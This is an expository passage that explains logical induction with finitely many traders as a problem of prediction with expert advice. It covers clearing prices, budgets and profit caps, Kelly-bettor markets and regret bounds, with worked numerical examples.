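# Logical induction with finitely many traders as prediction with expert advice

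## What are a logical inductor, a trader and an expert?

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to sentences of logic and mathematics before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revising those probabilities as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the idea, treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk.

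Prediction with expert advice is an older problem from machine learning. Each day, a learner hears forecasts from N sources, called experts, and makes its own forecast. Over time, it has to do nearly as well as the best expert. When the market in logical induction only has to withstand a fixed, finite list of N trading strategies, setting the prices becomes a problem of online learning (learning from data that arrive one item at a time), for which there are explicit numerical bounds.

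### Logical induction

Unlike the result of an unseen coin toss, the 87,653rd digit of π can be worked out by computation alone. A person who has not run the computation may still sensibly give a probability of 10% to the digit being a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" logically implies that it is, and a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2.

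The usual defence of probability theory has the same problem. It holds that a rational person's probabilities never allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the bettor lacks can already construct one, so only someone who knows every logical truth is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can carry out in reasonable time, and they require the prices to withstand those strategies only in the long run.

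For every sentence φ, the market offers a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If the price is 75 cents on some day, the reasoner behind the market gives φ a probability of 75% that day and will buy or sell shares of φ at that price.

The market receives new information day by day from the deductive process, a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day t contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most t characters. The aim is for sentences to have high prices long before they appear on the list.

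A plausible world on day t assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects propositional logic and everything proved so far. For example, if φ is true in such a world, then "not φ" is false in it, and "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both φ and ψ are. This requirement is deliberately weak, because ruling out every world with an undiscovered contradiction at the start would take logical omniscience, which the reasoner doesn't have. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 therefore stays plausible until the deductive process rules it out, even if the digit is really a 2.

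A trader is a rule that gives, for each day, the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices. Suppose only one sentence is on offer on day t. At price p, trader i buys s_i,t(p) shares, where a negative number means a sale. If the market price is set at p_t and the sentence has truth value y_t (1 for true, 0 for false), the trader's profit is s_i,t(p_t) · (y_t − p_t).

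A trader's total profit is the sum of its profits and losses on each sentence it trades. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The net cost is $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed "1+1=2", the trader is 53 cents ahead in the plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead in those where it is false, so it profits even though the deductive process has not settled the conjecture.

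A trader's demand must vary continuously with the price because the pricing algorithm depends on there being a price, between one at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, where it does neither. Without continuity, there may be no such price. For example, logicians can write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys this sentence below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above trades at every price, so no price balances the market. In effect, continuity means that the trader can distinguish prices only to finite precision.

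Now suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process reaches the sentence on day 100. Before then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those the trader has lost 50 cents per share, up to $49.50 by day 99. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so every share is worth a dollar, including those bought earlier. The trader's profit after n days is then n/2 dollars, and it keeps growing.

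This trader exploits the market, meaning that its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below and unbounded above. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes exploitation more loosely, as having holdings whose possible values grow without limit only in the positive direction. Suppose instead that a trader buys one share a day, again at 50 cents, of a sentence that the deductive process never settles. After n days it is n/2 dollars ahead in some plausible worlds and n/2 dollars behind in others. It does not exploit the market, because its possible losses are unbounded too.

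A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader that can keep buying at those prices exploits the market, even though none of its shares ever pay out.

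A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor.

Under this condition, prices must come to reflect any pattern in mathematics that an efficient program can spot, because if they kept failing to reflect it, some trader could keep profiting from the difference. For example, given a sequence of theorems that is easy to write down but very slow to prove, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proof takes. The guarantees concern limits, with poor bounds on how fast the prices get there, so they don't give a useful date by which prices will reflect a pattern.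 The 2016 paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Prediction with expert advice

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) is the textbook treatment of prediction with expert advice. A learner sees the forecasts of N experts before making its own. An expert is any source of such forecasts, such as a meteorologist, a statistical model, or a program whose workings nobody understands. For forecasts of yes-or-no events, each day t runs as follows.

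1. Every expert i announces a forecast f_i,t between 0 and 1.
2. The learner, having seen all N forecasts, announces its own forecast p_t.
3. The outcome y_t, either 0 or 1, becomes known.
4. The learner incurs the loss ℓ(p_t, y_t) and each expert i incurs the loss ℓ(f_i,t, y_t).

The function ℓ measures how bad a forecast turned out to be. Common choices are the squared loss (p − y)², the absolute loss |p − y|, and the logarithmic loss, which is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Regret after T days is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight:

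R_T = Σ_t ℓ(p_t, y_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ(f_i,t, y_t).

Prediction with expert advice assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, whereas classical statistics would assume a stable random process and try to estimate it. The outcomes may follow a fixed rule, occur by chance, or be chosen by an opponent who has studied the learner's habits. This suits mathematics fairly well, since the truth values of successive sentences are not random draws. But without a model of the outcomes there is no absolute standard of good forecasting, so the learner is judged relative to the experts, and small regret means very little if all N experts are hopeless.

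A simple case from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi shows how a guarantee can hold for every possible sequence of outcomes. Suppose that forecasts are yes or no and that one expert never errs, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistake yet. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of those experts were wrong too and drop out, so with N experts the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1,000 experts, that is at most nine mistakes, however long the game lasts.

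Usually no expert is perfect, so the learner does better to reduce a poor expert's weight than to drop the expert. Multiplicative weights algorithms do this by multiplying each expert's weight by a factor that depends on the expert's latest result. These algorithms give the two standard bounds.

For a loss that is convex in the forecast and stays between 0 and 1, a learner that knows T in advance can guarantee

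R_T ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For the logarithmic loss a learner can guarantee

R_T ≤ ln N,

with no dependence on T at all, even though a single day's logarithmic loss can be arbitrarily large. With 100 experts and 10,000 days, the first bound comes to about 152 and the second to about 4.6. Doubling the number of experts raises them to about 163 and 5.3, so a long list is cheap. If the learner doesn't know T in advance, the first bound roughly doubles. In general nobody can improve on it: Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a lower bound for the absolute loss that matches it, constant included.

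### The two side by side

| In the market | With expert advice |
|---|---|
| Trader i | Expert i |
| Wealth K_i,t of trader i after day t | Weight of expert i after day t |
| Price p_t | Learner's forecast p_t |
| Bounded profit for every trader | Small regret against every expert |

For the logarithmic loss, weight corresponds almost literally to wealth. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi imagine gamblers who bet their whole fortune on every race, dividing it among the horses in proportion to the probabilities they forecast. If the learner and the experts start with equal sums and bet this way, the regret is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the best expert's final fortune to the learner's, whatever the odds. So if the regret is at most ln N, the best expert ends up at most N times as rich as the learner.

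Bounded profit and small regret are related too, but they are not the same thing. Turn an expert with forecasts f_t into a trader that buys f_t − p shares at price p, so that it buys when it finds the sentence cheap and sells when it finds it dear. Its profit on day t satisfies

(f_t − p_t)(y_t − p_t) = ½ [(p_t − y_t)² − (f_t − y_t)² + (f_t − p_t)²].

The first two terms in the bracket are the day's regret in squared loss, and the last is never negative. So if the prices keep this trader's total profit to at most C, they also keep the regret against the expert to at most 2C. The converse fails, so for this kind of trader, bounded profit is a stricter condition on the prices than small regret. For example, if the price is 0.5 every day, the forecast is 0.8, and 65% of the sentences are true, then price and forecast have the same average squared loss, 0.25, and the regret over time is zero.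 The trader still makes an average of 4.5 cents a day, so its total profit grows without limit.

Experts and traders also differ in when they act. An expert must commit to its forecast before the learner does, while a trader's order to buy or sell is a function of today's price. Some traders have no forecast until that price exists, since a trader can base its forecast for a sentence on the sentence's market price. The corresponding kind of expert is a second-guessing expert, whose advice depends on the learner's forecast for the same day. The standard protocol does not allow such experts.

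Another difference is that the outcome becomes known every day in the third step of the protocol, but the deductive process doesn't guarantee this. A proof may arrive a million days after the trade, or never, if the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. Without y_t, we can't compute the loss or the regret. Logical induction instead values a trader's holdings in every plausible world at once, which has no counterpart in expert advice.

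The criterion covers infinitely many efficiently computable traders, so a bound that contains ln N is of no use as it stands. A bound is still possible with infinitely many experts. For the logarithmic loss, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi let the learner give each expert i a starting weight q_i, with all the weights summing to 1, and the learner's total loss then exceeds that of expert i by at most ln(1/q_i). If the weights start at ½ and halve from each expert to the next, this bound is about 0.7 for the first expert and 693 for the thousandth. But no learner can run infinitely many programs in a day, which is why the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues adds traders as the days pass. A fixed list of N traders avoids this difficulty, but it leaves the market with no protection against a trader that isn't on the list.

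## How does a market with finitely many traders set its prices?

If one trader buys and another sells at a price strictly between 0 and 1, one of them gains, so in general no price can keep all N traders from gaining. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues instead sets the price so that the traders gain almost nothing as a group, and it limits how much each trader can lose. This caps every trader's profit, because one trader can gain only slightly more than the others lose.

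The algorithm has three parts. Budgeter scales a trader's orders down so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget b. TradingFirm multiplies each budgeted order by a weight and adds the results to form the order of one combined trader. MarketMaker then finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ᵗ dollars on day t, whatever turns out to be true. The original TradingFirm adds a new trader every day. With a fixed list of N traders, it uses only N positive weights w_1, ..., w_N that sum to 1, and the simplest choice is to set each weight to 1/N.

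### The clearing price

Suppose the market offers one sentence on day t. Every trader first submits its order as a function of the price, then the market picks the price, and then the orders go through at that price. The combined trader's order at price p is

D_t(p) = Σ_i w_i s_i,t(p),

and at the price p_t it gains D_t(p_t) · (y_t − p_t). The market needs a price at which this product is zero or negative both for y_t = 1 and for y_t = 0. If D_t is continuous, there always is one.

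1. If D_t(0) ≤ 0, set p_t = 0. The combined trader sells at a price of 0 or does nothing, and its gain, D_t(0) · y_t, is at most zero.
2. If D_t(1) ≥ 0, set p_t = 1. The combined trader buys at a price of 1 or does nothing, and its gain, D_t(1) · (y_t − 1), is at most zero.
3. Otherwise D_t is positive at 0 and negative at 1. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other is zero somewhere in between. Set p_t at such a point, and the gain is zero for both truth values.

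A price of any of these kinds is a clearing price. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, prove the same theorem for a game between a forecaster and a gambler called Skeptic. Each day Skeptic announces a continuous betting rule, and the forecaster can then choose a probability that keeps Skeptic's capital from rising, even if an opponent picks the outcomes. In the market, the combined trader plays the role of Skeptic. To find the price, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer check the order at the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1, keep the upper half if the order is positive and the lower half otherwise, and repeat. Ten rounds narrow the price to an interval about a thousandth wide.

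For example, suppose three traders with equal weights place the orders 0.8 − p, 0.3 − p and −0.1 at price p. The third trader sells a tenth of a share at any price. The orders add up to 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.5.

| Trader | Order at price p | Order at 0.5 | Gain if true | Gain if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 − p | buys 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.3 − p | sells 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
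| 3 | −0.1 | sells 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Both columns of gains add up to zero. If trader 1 has a weight of ½ and the others ¼ each, the combined order is 0.45 − 0.75p and the price rises to 0.6. If the weights are equal again but trader 3 sells 1.5 shares instead of 0.1, the orders add up to −0.4 − 2p, which is negative at every price, so the price is 0. At that price, traders 1 and 2 buy 1.1 shares in total and the market buys the remaining 0.4. The traders as a group then lose 40 cents if the sentence is true and break even if it is false.

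A computer can't always write down the exact clearing price. For instance, if the combined order is 1 − 2p² shares at price p, the clearing price is 1/√2, which is irrational. At a price of 0.707, the combined trader buys about 0.0003 shares and gains at most 0.00009 dollars. This is within the allowance of 2⁻ᵗ dollars on day t up to day 13, but from day 14 the price needs more decimals. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... never exceeds 1, the combined trader gains less than a dollar over all the days.

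When several sentences are traded each day, their prices can depend on one another. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares the price p of φ with the price q of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, each in an amount equal to the price difference. Suppose the market has one other trader, with equal weight, that orders 0.7 − p shares of φ and places no order for "not not φ". The orders for φ add up to (q − p) + (0.7 − p), and the only order for "not not φ" is p − q. Both totals are zero only if p = q = 0.7, so the market prices "not not φ" at 0.7 even though neither trader has its own estimate of that sentence's value.

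MarketMaker relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem here, because the intermediate value theorem doesn't cover this case. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the map sends to itself. MarketMaker's map takes a list of prices and adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader would order at those prices. It then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. At a fixed point, the combined trader buys a sentence only if its price is already 1 and sells only if it is already 0, so it cannot gain, whichever sentences are true. The theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, so the original MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices one after another until the possible gain is within the allowance. Each check takes finitely many steps, because only the sentences in that day's orders matter.

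MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. Its guarantee covers every assignment of true and false to the sentences, including contradictory ones. Proofs affect the prices only through the traders' strategies and Budgeter.

### Why demand must be continuous

Without continuity, step 3 of the proof fails, and a trader can be guaranteed a profit every day. One example uses the earlier sentence, here called χ_t, that is true if and only if its own price p_t is below 50 cents. The trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If it buys, χ_t is true and it gains 1 − p_t. If it sells, χ_t is false and it gains p_t. It therefore makes at least 50 cents every day, whatever price the market sets.

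A continuous version of this trader buys one share below 49 cents, sells one share above 51 cents, and orders (0.5 − p)/0.01 shares in between, where p is the price in dollars. If it is the only trader, the market clears at 50 cents, where the trader orders no shares and gains nothing.

At that price χ_t is false, since 50 cents is not below 50 cents. A second trader might try to profit by selling a tenth of a share every day. With equal weights, this moves the clearing price to 49.9 cents, which makes χ_t true, and the seller loses about 5 cents to the first trader. The guarantee holds even though the price determines whether χ_t is true, because at a clearing price the combined trader gains nothing in either case.

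A price of 50 cents for a false sentence is still a bad price, and anyone who could see the exact price would know it. But a continuous trader cannot react to an arbitrarily small difference in price, so it cannot turn that knowledge into a large profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a full logical inductor's prices for such sentences tend to the threshold. For example, if the nth sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents, that price tends to 80 cents as n grows.

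The same difficulty appeared earlier in forecasting. The statistician Philip Dawid used outcomes that are 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise to show that no forecasting method can be reliable for every sequence of outcomes. Vovk and colleagues give a reply similar to the one above. Their forecasts tend to 0.5 on Dawid's outcomes, and an observer who can read the forecasts only to finite precision finds nothing wrong with them. They say that with sharp cut-offs, the forecaster appears to need some randomness in its forecasts.

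### Budgets

A clearing price prevents the traders from profiting as a group, but one trader can still profit at the others' expense. Suppose the three traders in the table place the same orders every day and every day's sentence is true. Trader 1 gains 15 cents a day forever without ever risking more than 15 cents, so it exploits the market. Its gains come from traders 2 and 3, whose losses grow without limit. The market prevents this by limiting traders' losses.

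Suppose for now that each day's truth value is known before the next day's trading. A trader with budget b starts with wealth K_i,0 = b, and its wealth K_i,t after day t is b plus its profit so far. An order of s shares at price p can lose p·s if the trader buys, since the sentence may be false, and (1 − p)·|s| if it sells, since the sentence may be true. Write L_i,t(p) for this largest possible loss. Budgeter replaces the order s_i,t(p) by

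s_i,t(p) / max(1, L_i,t(p) / K_i,t−1).

Budgeter leaves an order unchanged if the trader's remaining wealth covers the largest possible loss. Otherwise, it reduces the order until that loss equals the remaining wealth. The reduced order is still a continuous function of the price, so a clearing price exists. When the deductive process takes longer to decide sentences, Budgeter uses the largest possible loss over all plausible worlds.

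For example, suppose a trader has 30 cents left of a $1 budget and orders 2 shares at 50 cents each. It would lose $1 if the sentence were false, so Budgeter cuts the order to 0.6 shares, which can lose at most 30 cents. In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, Budgeter sets all of a trader's later orders to zero once its original orders would have used up the budget in some world that was plausible at the time. This trader therefore can't trade again, even if the sentence turns out to be true and it makes money on the trade. A rule that let the trader continue with whatever it had left would give the same profit caps, since these depend only on no trader losing more than its budget.

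Here is what happens to the three traders if each has a budget of $1 and every sentence is true.

| Days | Price | Trader 1's gain over these days | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.50 | $1.50 | Trader 2 has lost its dollar |
| 11–26 | 0.70 | $0.48 | Trader 3 has 2 cents left |
| 27 | about 0.73 | $0.02 | Trader 3 has lost its dollar |
| 28 onwards | 0.80 | nothing | Trader 1 no longer trades |

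After trader 2 drops out, the remaining orders are 0.8 − p and −0.1, which cancel at 70 cents. After trader 3 drops out too, only 0.8 − p remains, so the price is 80 cents.

In this example, the market learns only through wrong traders running out of money. Trader 2 keeps its full influence on the price until its tenth and last loss, whereas an expert in a multiplicative weights algorithm loses influence with each bad forecast. Even though every sentence is true, the price stays at 80 cents forever because no trader on the list buys at that price.

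### The profit cap

Trader 1 ends with a profit of exactly $2, which is all that the other two had to lose. The general bound follows in the same way. Let G_i be the total profit of budgeted trader i after any number of days. If the market clears exactly every day, the combined trader has gained nothing, so

Σ_j w_j G_j ≤ 0.

No trader has lost more than b, so G_j ≥ −b for every j. Moving the other traders to the right-hand side gives

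w_i G_i ≤ −Σ_{j≠i} w_j G_j ≤ b · (1 − w_i), and so G_i ≤ b · (1/w_i − 1).

With weights of 1/N and budgets of $1, no trader gains more than N − 1 dollars. For three traders this cap is $2, and trader 1 reaches it, so no smaller cap can hold in general.

MarketMaker's allowances of 2⁻ᵗ make the cap somewhat larger. The combined trader may then gain up to a dollar in all, so the first inequality becomes Σ_j w_j G_j < 1. With equal weights and budgets of 1, the profits add up to less than N, and since the other N − 1 traders have lost at most a dollar each,

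G_i < N + (N − 1) = 2N − 1.

For N = 100 traders, the two caps are $99 and $199. The difference comes only from arithmetical precision. If the allowance on day t is 2⁻ᵗ/100, the larger cap falls to 1.01N − 1.

Neither cap depends on the number of days, so a trader on the list that stays within its budget cannot keep profiting from the same mistake in the prices indefinitely. If it could make at least a cent a day from the mistake, without ever losing on other days, a market of 100 traders would have to stop making the mistake within 19,900 days. The guarantees of MarketMaker and Budgeter hold in each plausible world separately, so the argument does too, and it does not require anyone to know the truth values.

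### Traders that lose more than their budget

The caps apply to the budgeted versions of the traders. If a trader's net worth stays above −b in every plausible world, Budgeter never changes the trader's orders, so the cap also holds for the original trader. But a trader may lose more than b at first and still make an unlimited profit later, and a single fixed budget does not prevent this.

Suppose a market has one trader on its list, with a budget of $1. On day 1 the trader orders 3 shares of a sentence at any price, so the market sets the price at $1. The sentence turns out to be false. The original trader, which has no budget, loses $3. The budgeted version buys one share, loses its dollar and can't trade again. From day 2 the combined order is zero at every price, so every price clears. Suppose the market sets the price at 50 cents each day, and the original trader buys one share a day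 of sentences that all turn out to be true. It gains 50 cents a day, and its net worth never falls below −$3.50 and has no upper limit. A trader on the list therefore exploits the market as the criterion defines it, and the prices never adjust because Budgeter has removed that trader's orders.

A budget of $4 would have been enough here, but nobody knows in advance how much a trader will lose before it starts to win. So Garrabrant and colleagues enter every trader many times, with budgets of b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the copies with larger budgets smaller weights. For N traders, the copy of trader i with budget b can have weight 2⁻ᵇ/N, and these weights again sum to 1.

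The market can compute the combined order even though the list of copies is infinite. If a trader never orders more than one share a day, it can have lost at most t dollars by the end of day t, so a budget above t has not yet limited its trades. The market can therefore treat all copies with budgets above t as a single copy with weight 2⁻ᵗ/N.

To find the cap, add up the most that all the copies together can lose. A copy with budget b loses at most b and has weight 2⁻ᵇ/N, so the N traders' copies lose at most

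N · Σ_b b · 2⁻ᵇ/N = Σ_b b · 2⁻ᵇ = 2

in the combined trader's accounts. The combined trader gains less than 1. The profit G of any single copy therefore satisfies

(2⁻ᵇ/N) · G < 1 + 2, and so G < 3N · 2ᵇ.

If a trader on the list exploited the market, its losses would stay below b for some whole number b. The copy with budget b would then trade exactly as the original does, and its profit would stay below 3N · 2ᵇ. But exploiting the market requires unbounded profit, so none of the N traders exploits it, and the logical induction criterion holds for this trader class. The trader that lost $3 on its first day is now safe to include, since its copy with a budget of $4 cannot gain more than $48.

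The cap doubles with every extra dollar of budget, which makes it useless in practice for traders with large losses. A trader on a list of 100 that may fall $20 behind, but never $21, has a cap of over 600 million dollars. The proof still holds because the criterion only requires the cap to be finite, but the cap's size matters for a finite market that is supposed to give useful bounds.

Other weights do much better. Use only the budgets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give the copy of each trader with budget b the weight 3/(4b²N). For each trader the weights are then 3/4, 3/16, 3/64, ..., divided by N, and over all the traders they sum to 1. The copies can lose at most ¾ · (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) = 1.5 in the combined trader's accounts, so

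(3/(4b²N)) · G < 1 + 1.5, and so G < (10/3) · N · b².

The new cap is slightly worse for a budget of 4, at about 53N instead of 48N, but much better for a budget of 16, at about 853N instead of 196,608N. The trader that may fall $20 behind needs the copy with a budget of 32, whose cap is about $341,000 with 100 traders.

### Safe prices as market prices

A market built from N traders produces prices that none of them can exploit. John Wentworth proves a converse in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*. Any prices that no trader in a given set can exploit could have come from a market containing those traders and one more.

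The proof starts from any sequence of prices p_1, p_2, ... that none of the N traders exploits. It gives each trader a budget and has the further trader, M, place the exact opposite of their combined budgeted orders. The orders then cancel at the price p_t, so p_t is a clearing price.

So far this would work for any prices, even a price of 50 cents for "1+1=2" every day. The choice of prices matters because M has a budget too. M loses exactly what the other traders gain, so if one of them exploited the prices and had a large enough budget, M's losses would grow without limit and Budgeter would eventually cut M off. If none of them exploits the prices, each budgeted trader's gain has an upper limit, and M can take the other side of every trade forever as long as its budget is larger than the sum of those N limits.

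A reader's comment on the post points out that this market differs from the original, in which MarketMaker faces one combined trader and no trader takes the other side. The comment adds that this difference is easy to remove for a full logical inductor. If a strategy runs in polynomial time, so does its opposite, so the list of all efficiently computable traders already contains one that takes the other side. A finite list need not contain the opposite of any of its traders, so M is a real addition here.

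Since M cancels the other orders at every price, every price clears, and MarketMaker could have chosen a different one. If no trader orders more than one share a day, M can make p_t the only clearing price by ordering an extra p_t − p shares at each price p on day t. The orders then add up to p_t − p, which is zero only at p_t. The extra order is also zero at that price, so it costs M nothing, and an additional budget of N + 1 dollars is enough to keep Budgeter from changing M's orders at other prices.

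The theorem doesn't help compute the prices, because writing M's strategy in this form requires already having them. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* notes that the theorem also doesn't imply that simulating a market is the only way to obtain safe prices. A short formula, such as one that averages the forecasts of the traders on the list, might produce them just as well.

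## When the traders are forecasters, is the price a weighted average of their forecasts?

If every trader is a Kelly bettor, the price is exactly the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. A Kelly bettor chooses its stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of its resulting wealth under its own forecast. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses how a market of such traders behaves and connects it to Bayes' rule and to regret.

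Suppose that one sentence is traded each day, that trader i gives it a probability q_i without looking at the price, and that everyone learns whether the sentence is true before the next day's trading.

### The order of a Kelly bettor

A trader that maximizes expected profit spends all its money on a sentence whenever the price is below its forecast, so it loses everything the first time such a sentence is false. Maximizing the expected logarithm of its wealth prevents this. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no expected gain can make up for a chance of losing everything.

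If a trader with wealth K buys s shares at price p, it has K + s(1 − p) if the sentence is true and K − sp if it is false. A Kelly bettor with forecast q therefore chooses s to maximise

q ln(K + s(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(K − sp).

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives

q(1 − p)(K − sp) = (1 − q)p(K + s(1 − p)).

Collecting the terms with K on one side and those with s on the other leaves K(q − p) = s·p(1 − p), so the order is

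s = K(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The trader buys when the price is below its forecast and sells when it is above, and a trader with twice the wealth places twice the order. All N orders have the same denominator, so they add up to zero exactly when Σ_i K_i(q_i − p) = 0. The clearing price is therefore

p = Σ_i K_i q_i / Σ_i K_i.

The market can compute this price directly instead of searching for it by repeated halving. Substituting the order into the formula for the trader's wealth shows that K_i becomes K_i·q_i/p if the sentence is true and K_i·(1 − q_i)/(1 − p) if it is false.

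For example, suppose three traders have a dollar each and forecasts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The price is 1.6/3, or about 0.533.

| Forecast | Order | Wealth if true | Wealth if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | buys 1.47 shares | $1.69 | $0.21 |
| 0.5 | sells 0.13 shares | $0.94 | $1.07 |
| 0.2 | sells 1.34 shares | $0.38 | $1.71 |

If the sentence is true, the traders' shares of the total wealth go from a third each to 0.5625, 0.3125 and 0.125. If they make the same forecasts the next day, the price is 0.6875. After five true sentences in a row, the first trader owns about 95% of the wealth and the price is 0.88. Unlike a trader that always orders q − p shares, a Kelly bettor loses influence with every forecast that is worse than the price. It goes bankrupt only if it forecasts exactly 0 or 1 and is wrong. Otherwise, it can recover if its forecasts improve.

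### Bayes' rule and the ln N bound

The wealth shares change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone picks a trader at random, choosing trader i with probability equal to its wealth share w_i, and then makes the sentence true with probability q_i. The probability of "true" is then Σ_i w_i q_i, which is the price p. If the outcome is "true", Bayes' rule gives a probability of w_i q_i/p that the person picked trader i, and this is also trader i's new wealth share.

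Mathematical sentences do not arise in this way, and perhaps none of the traders forecasts well. The market's regret in logarithmic loss is still small for any sequence of truth values, and the proof assumes only that trading moves money around without creating any.

Let the total wealth be 1, let w_i now be trader i's starting share, and write L and L_i for the total logarithmic losses of the prices and of trader i's forecasts. Each day, trader i's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave to it. The logarithm of this factor is the market's loss that day minus the trader's loss. After T days, the trader's wealth is therefore

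K_i,T = w_i · e^(L − L_i).

No trader can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and

L − L_i ≤ ln(1/w_i).

If all N traders start with equal wealth, the market's regret is at most ln N. The proof also gives the exact regret against each trader, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trader's final share of the wealth to its starting share. In the example, if the sentence is true, the market's loss is 0.629 and the first trader's is 0.105. The market's regret against that trader is the difference, about 0.523, which equals ln(0.5625 ÷ 0.3333).

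With N traders, no way of setting prices can guarantee in general that the market's loss exceeds the best trader's by less than ln N. Take eight traders and three sentences, and let each trader be certain of a different one of the eight possible sequences of truth values. The prices, multiplied together, give at least one sequence a probability of at most 1/8. On that sequence the market's loss is at least ln 8, while the trader who was certain of it has no loss.

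### Simulated markets

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth, whose forecasts they drew at random between 0 and 1. The traders bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, even though no trader changed its forecast. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times and wealth was concentrated around forecasts of two thirds. The distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the one Bayes' rule gives if every probability is considered equally likely at the start. The mean of that Bayesian distribution is 11/17, or about 0.65.

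Many gamblers find Kelly bets too risky and stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount with the forecast λq + (1 − λ)p, which lies between the trader's own forecast q and the price p. They argue that giving the price some weight is often sensible, and mention an online forecasting contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

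The price in a market of fractional Kelly bettors is still a weighted average, with weights λ_i K_i. But when all 100 traders in the simulation staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed much more volatile than the observed frequency. The price closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each round counted 4% less than the round after it. The researchers had tuned this discount by hand. Wealth was also spread more evenly than Bayes' rule would make it.

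A weaker regret bound still holds. Let r be the probability that trader i gave to the outcome divided by the probability the market gave to it. With fraction λ, the trader's wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ + λr, and since the logarithm is concave, ln(1 − λ + λr) ≥ λ ln r. By the argument about total wealth, λ(L − L_i) ≤ ln(1/w_i), so with equal starting wealth the regret is at most (ln N)/λ. For 100 traders, this is about 23 when λ = 0.2, compared with 4.6 when λ = 1.

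### Weighted majority and Hedge

Multiplicative weights algorithms work in the same way for other losses, with weights in place of wealth. The weighted majority algorithm handles forecasts that are simply yes or no. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, the learner follows the weighted vote, and the learner halves the weight of each expert that was wrong. In their lecture notes, Mądry, Duc and Dudeanu (2012), in *CS-621 Theory Gems*, give a short proof of how well this does. When the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After m mistakes it is at most N(¾)^m. If the best expert has made m* mistakes, its own weight is still (½)^m*, and this cannot exceed the total. It follows that

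m ≤ 2.4(m* + log₂ N),

where 2.4 is a rounded constant. With 100 experts, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the learner makes at most about 40. Milder penalties bring the factor in front of m* close to 2, but no deterministic yes-or-no rule gets below 2. An opponent who knows the rule can make the learner wrong every day, while of two experts that always say yes and always say no, one is wrong at most half the time.

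A learner that can forecast any number between 0 and 1 avoids this problem. The exponential weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, forecasts the weighted average of the experts' forecasts q_i. After each day, it multiplies the weight of expert i by e^(−ηℓ(q_i, y)), where η > 0 is the learning rate. For a loss that is convex in the forecast and lies between 0 and 1, the proof in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi tracks the total weight W_t, which starts at W_0 = N.

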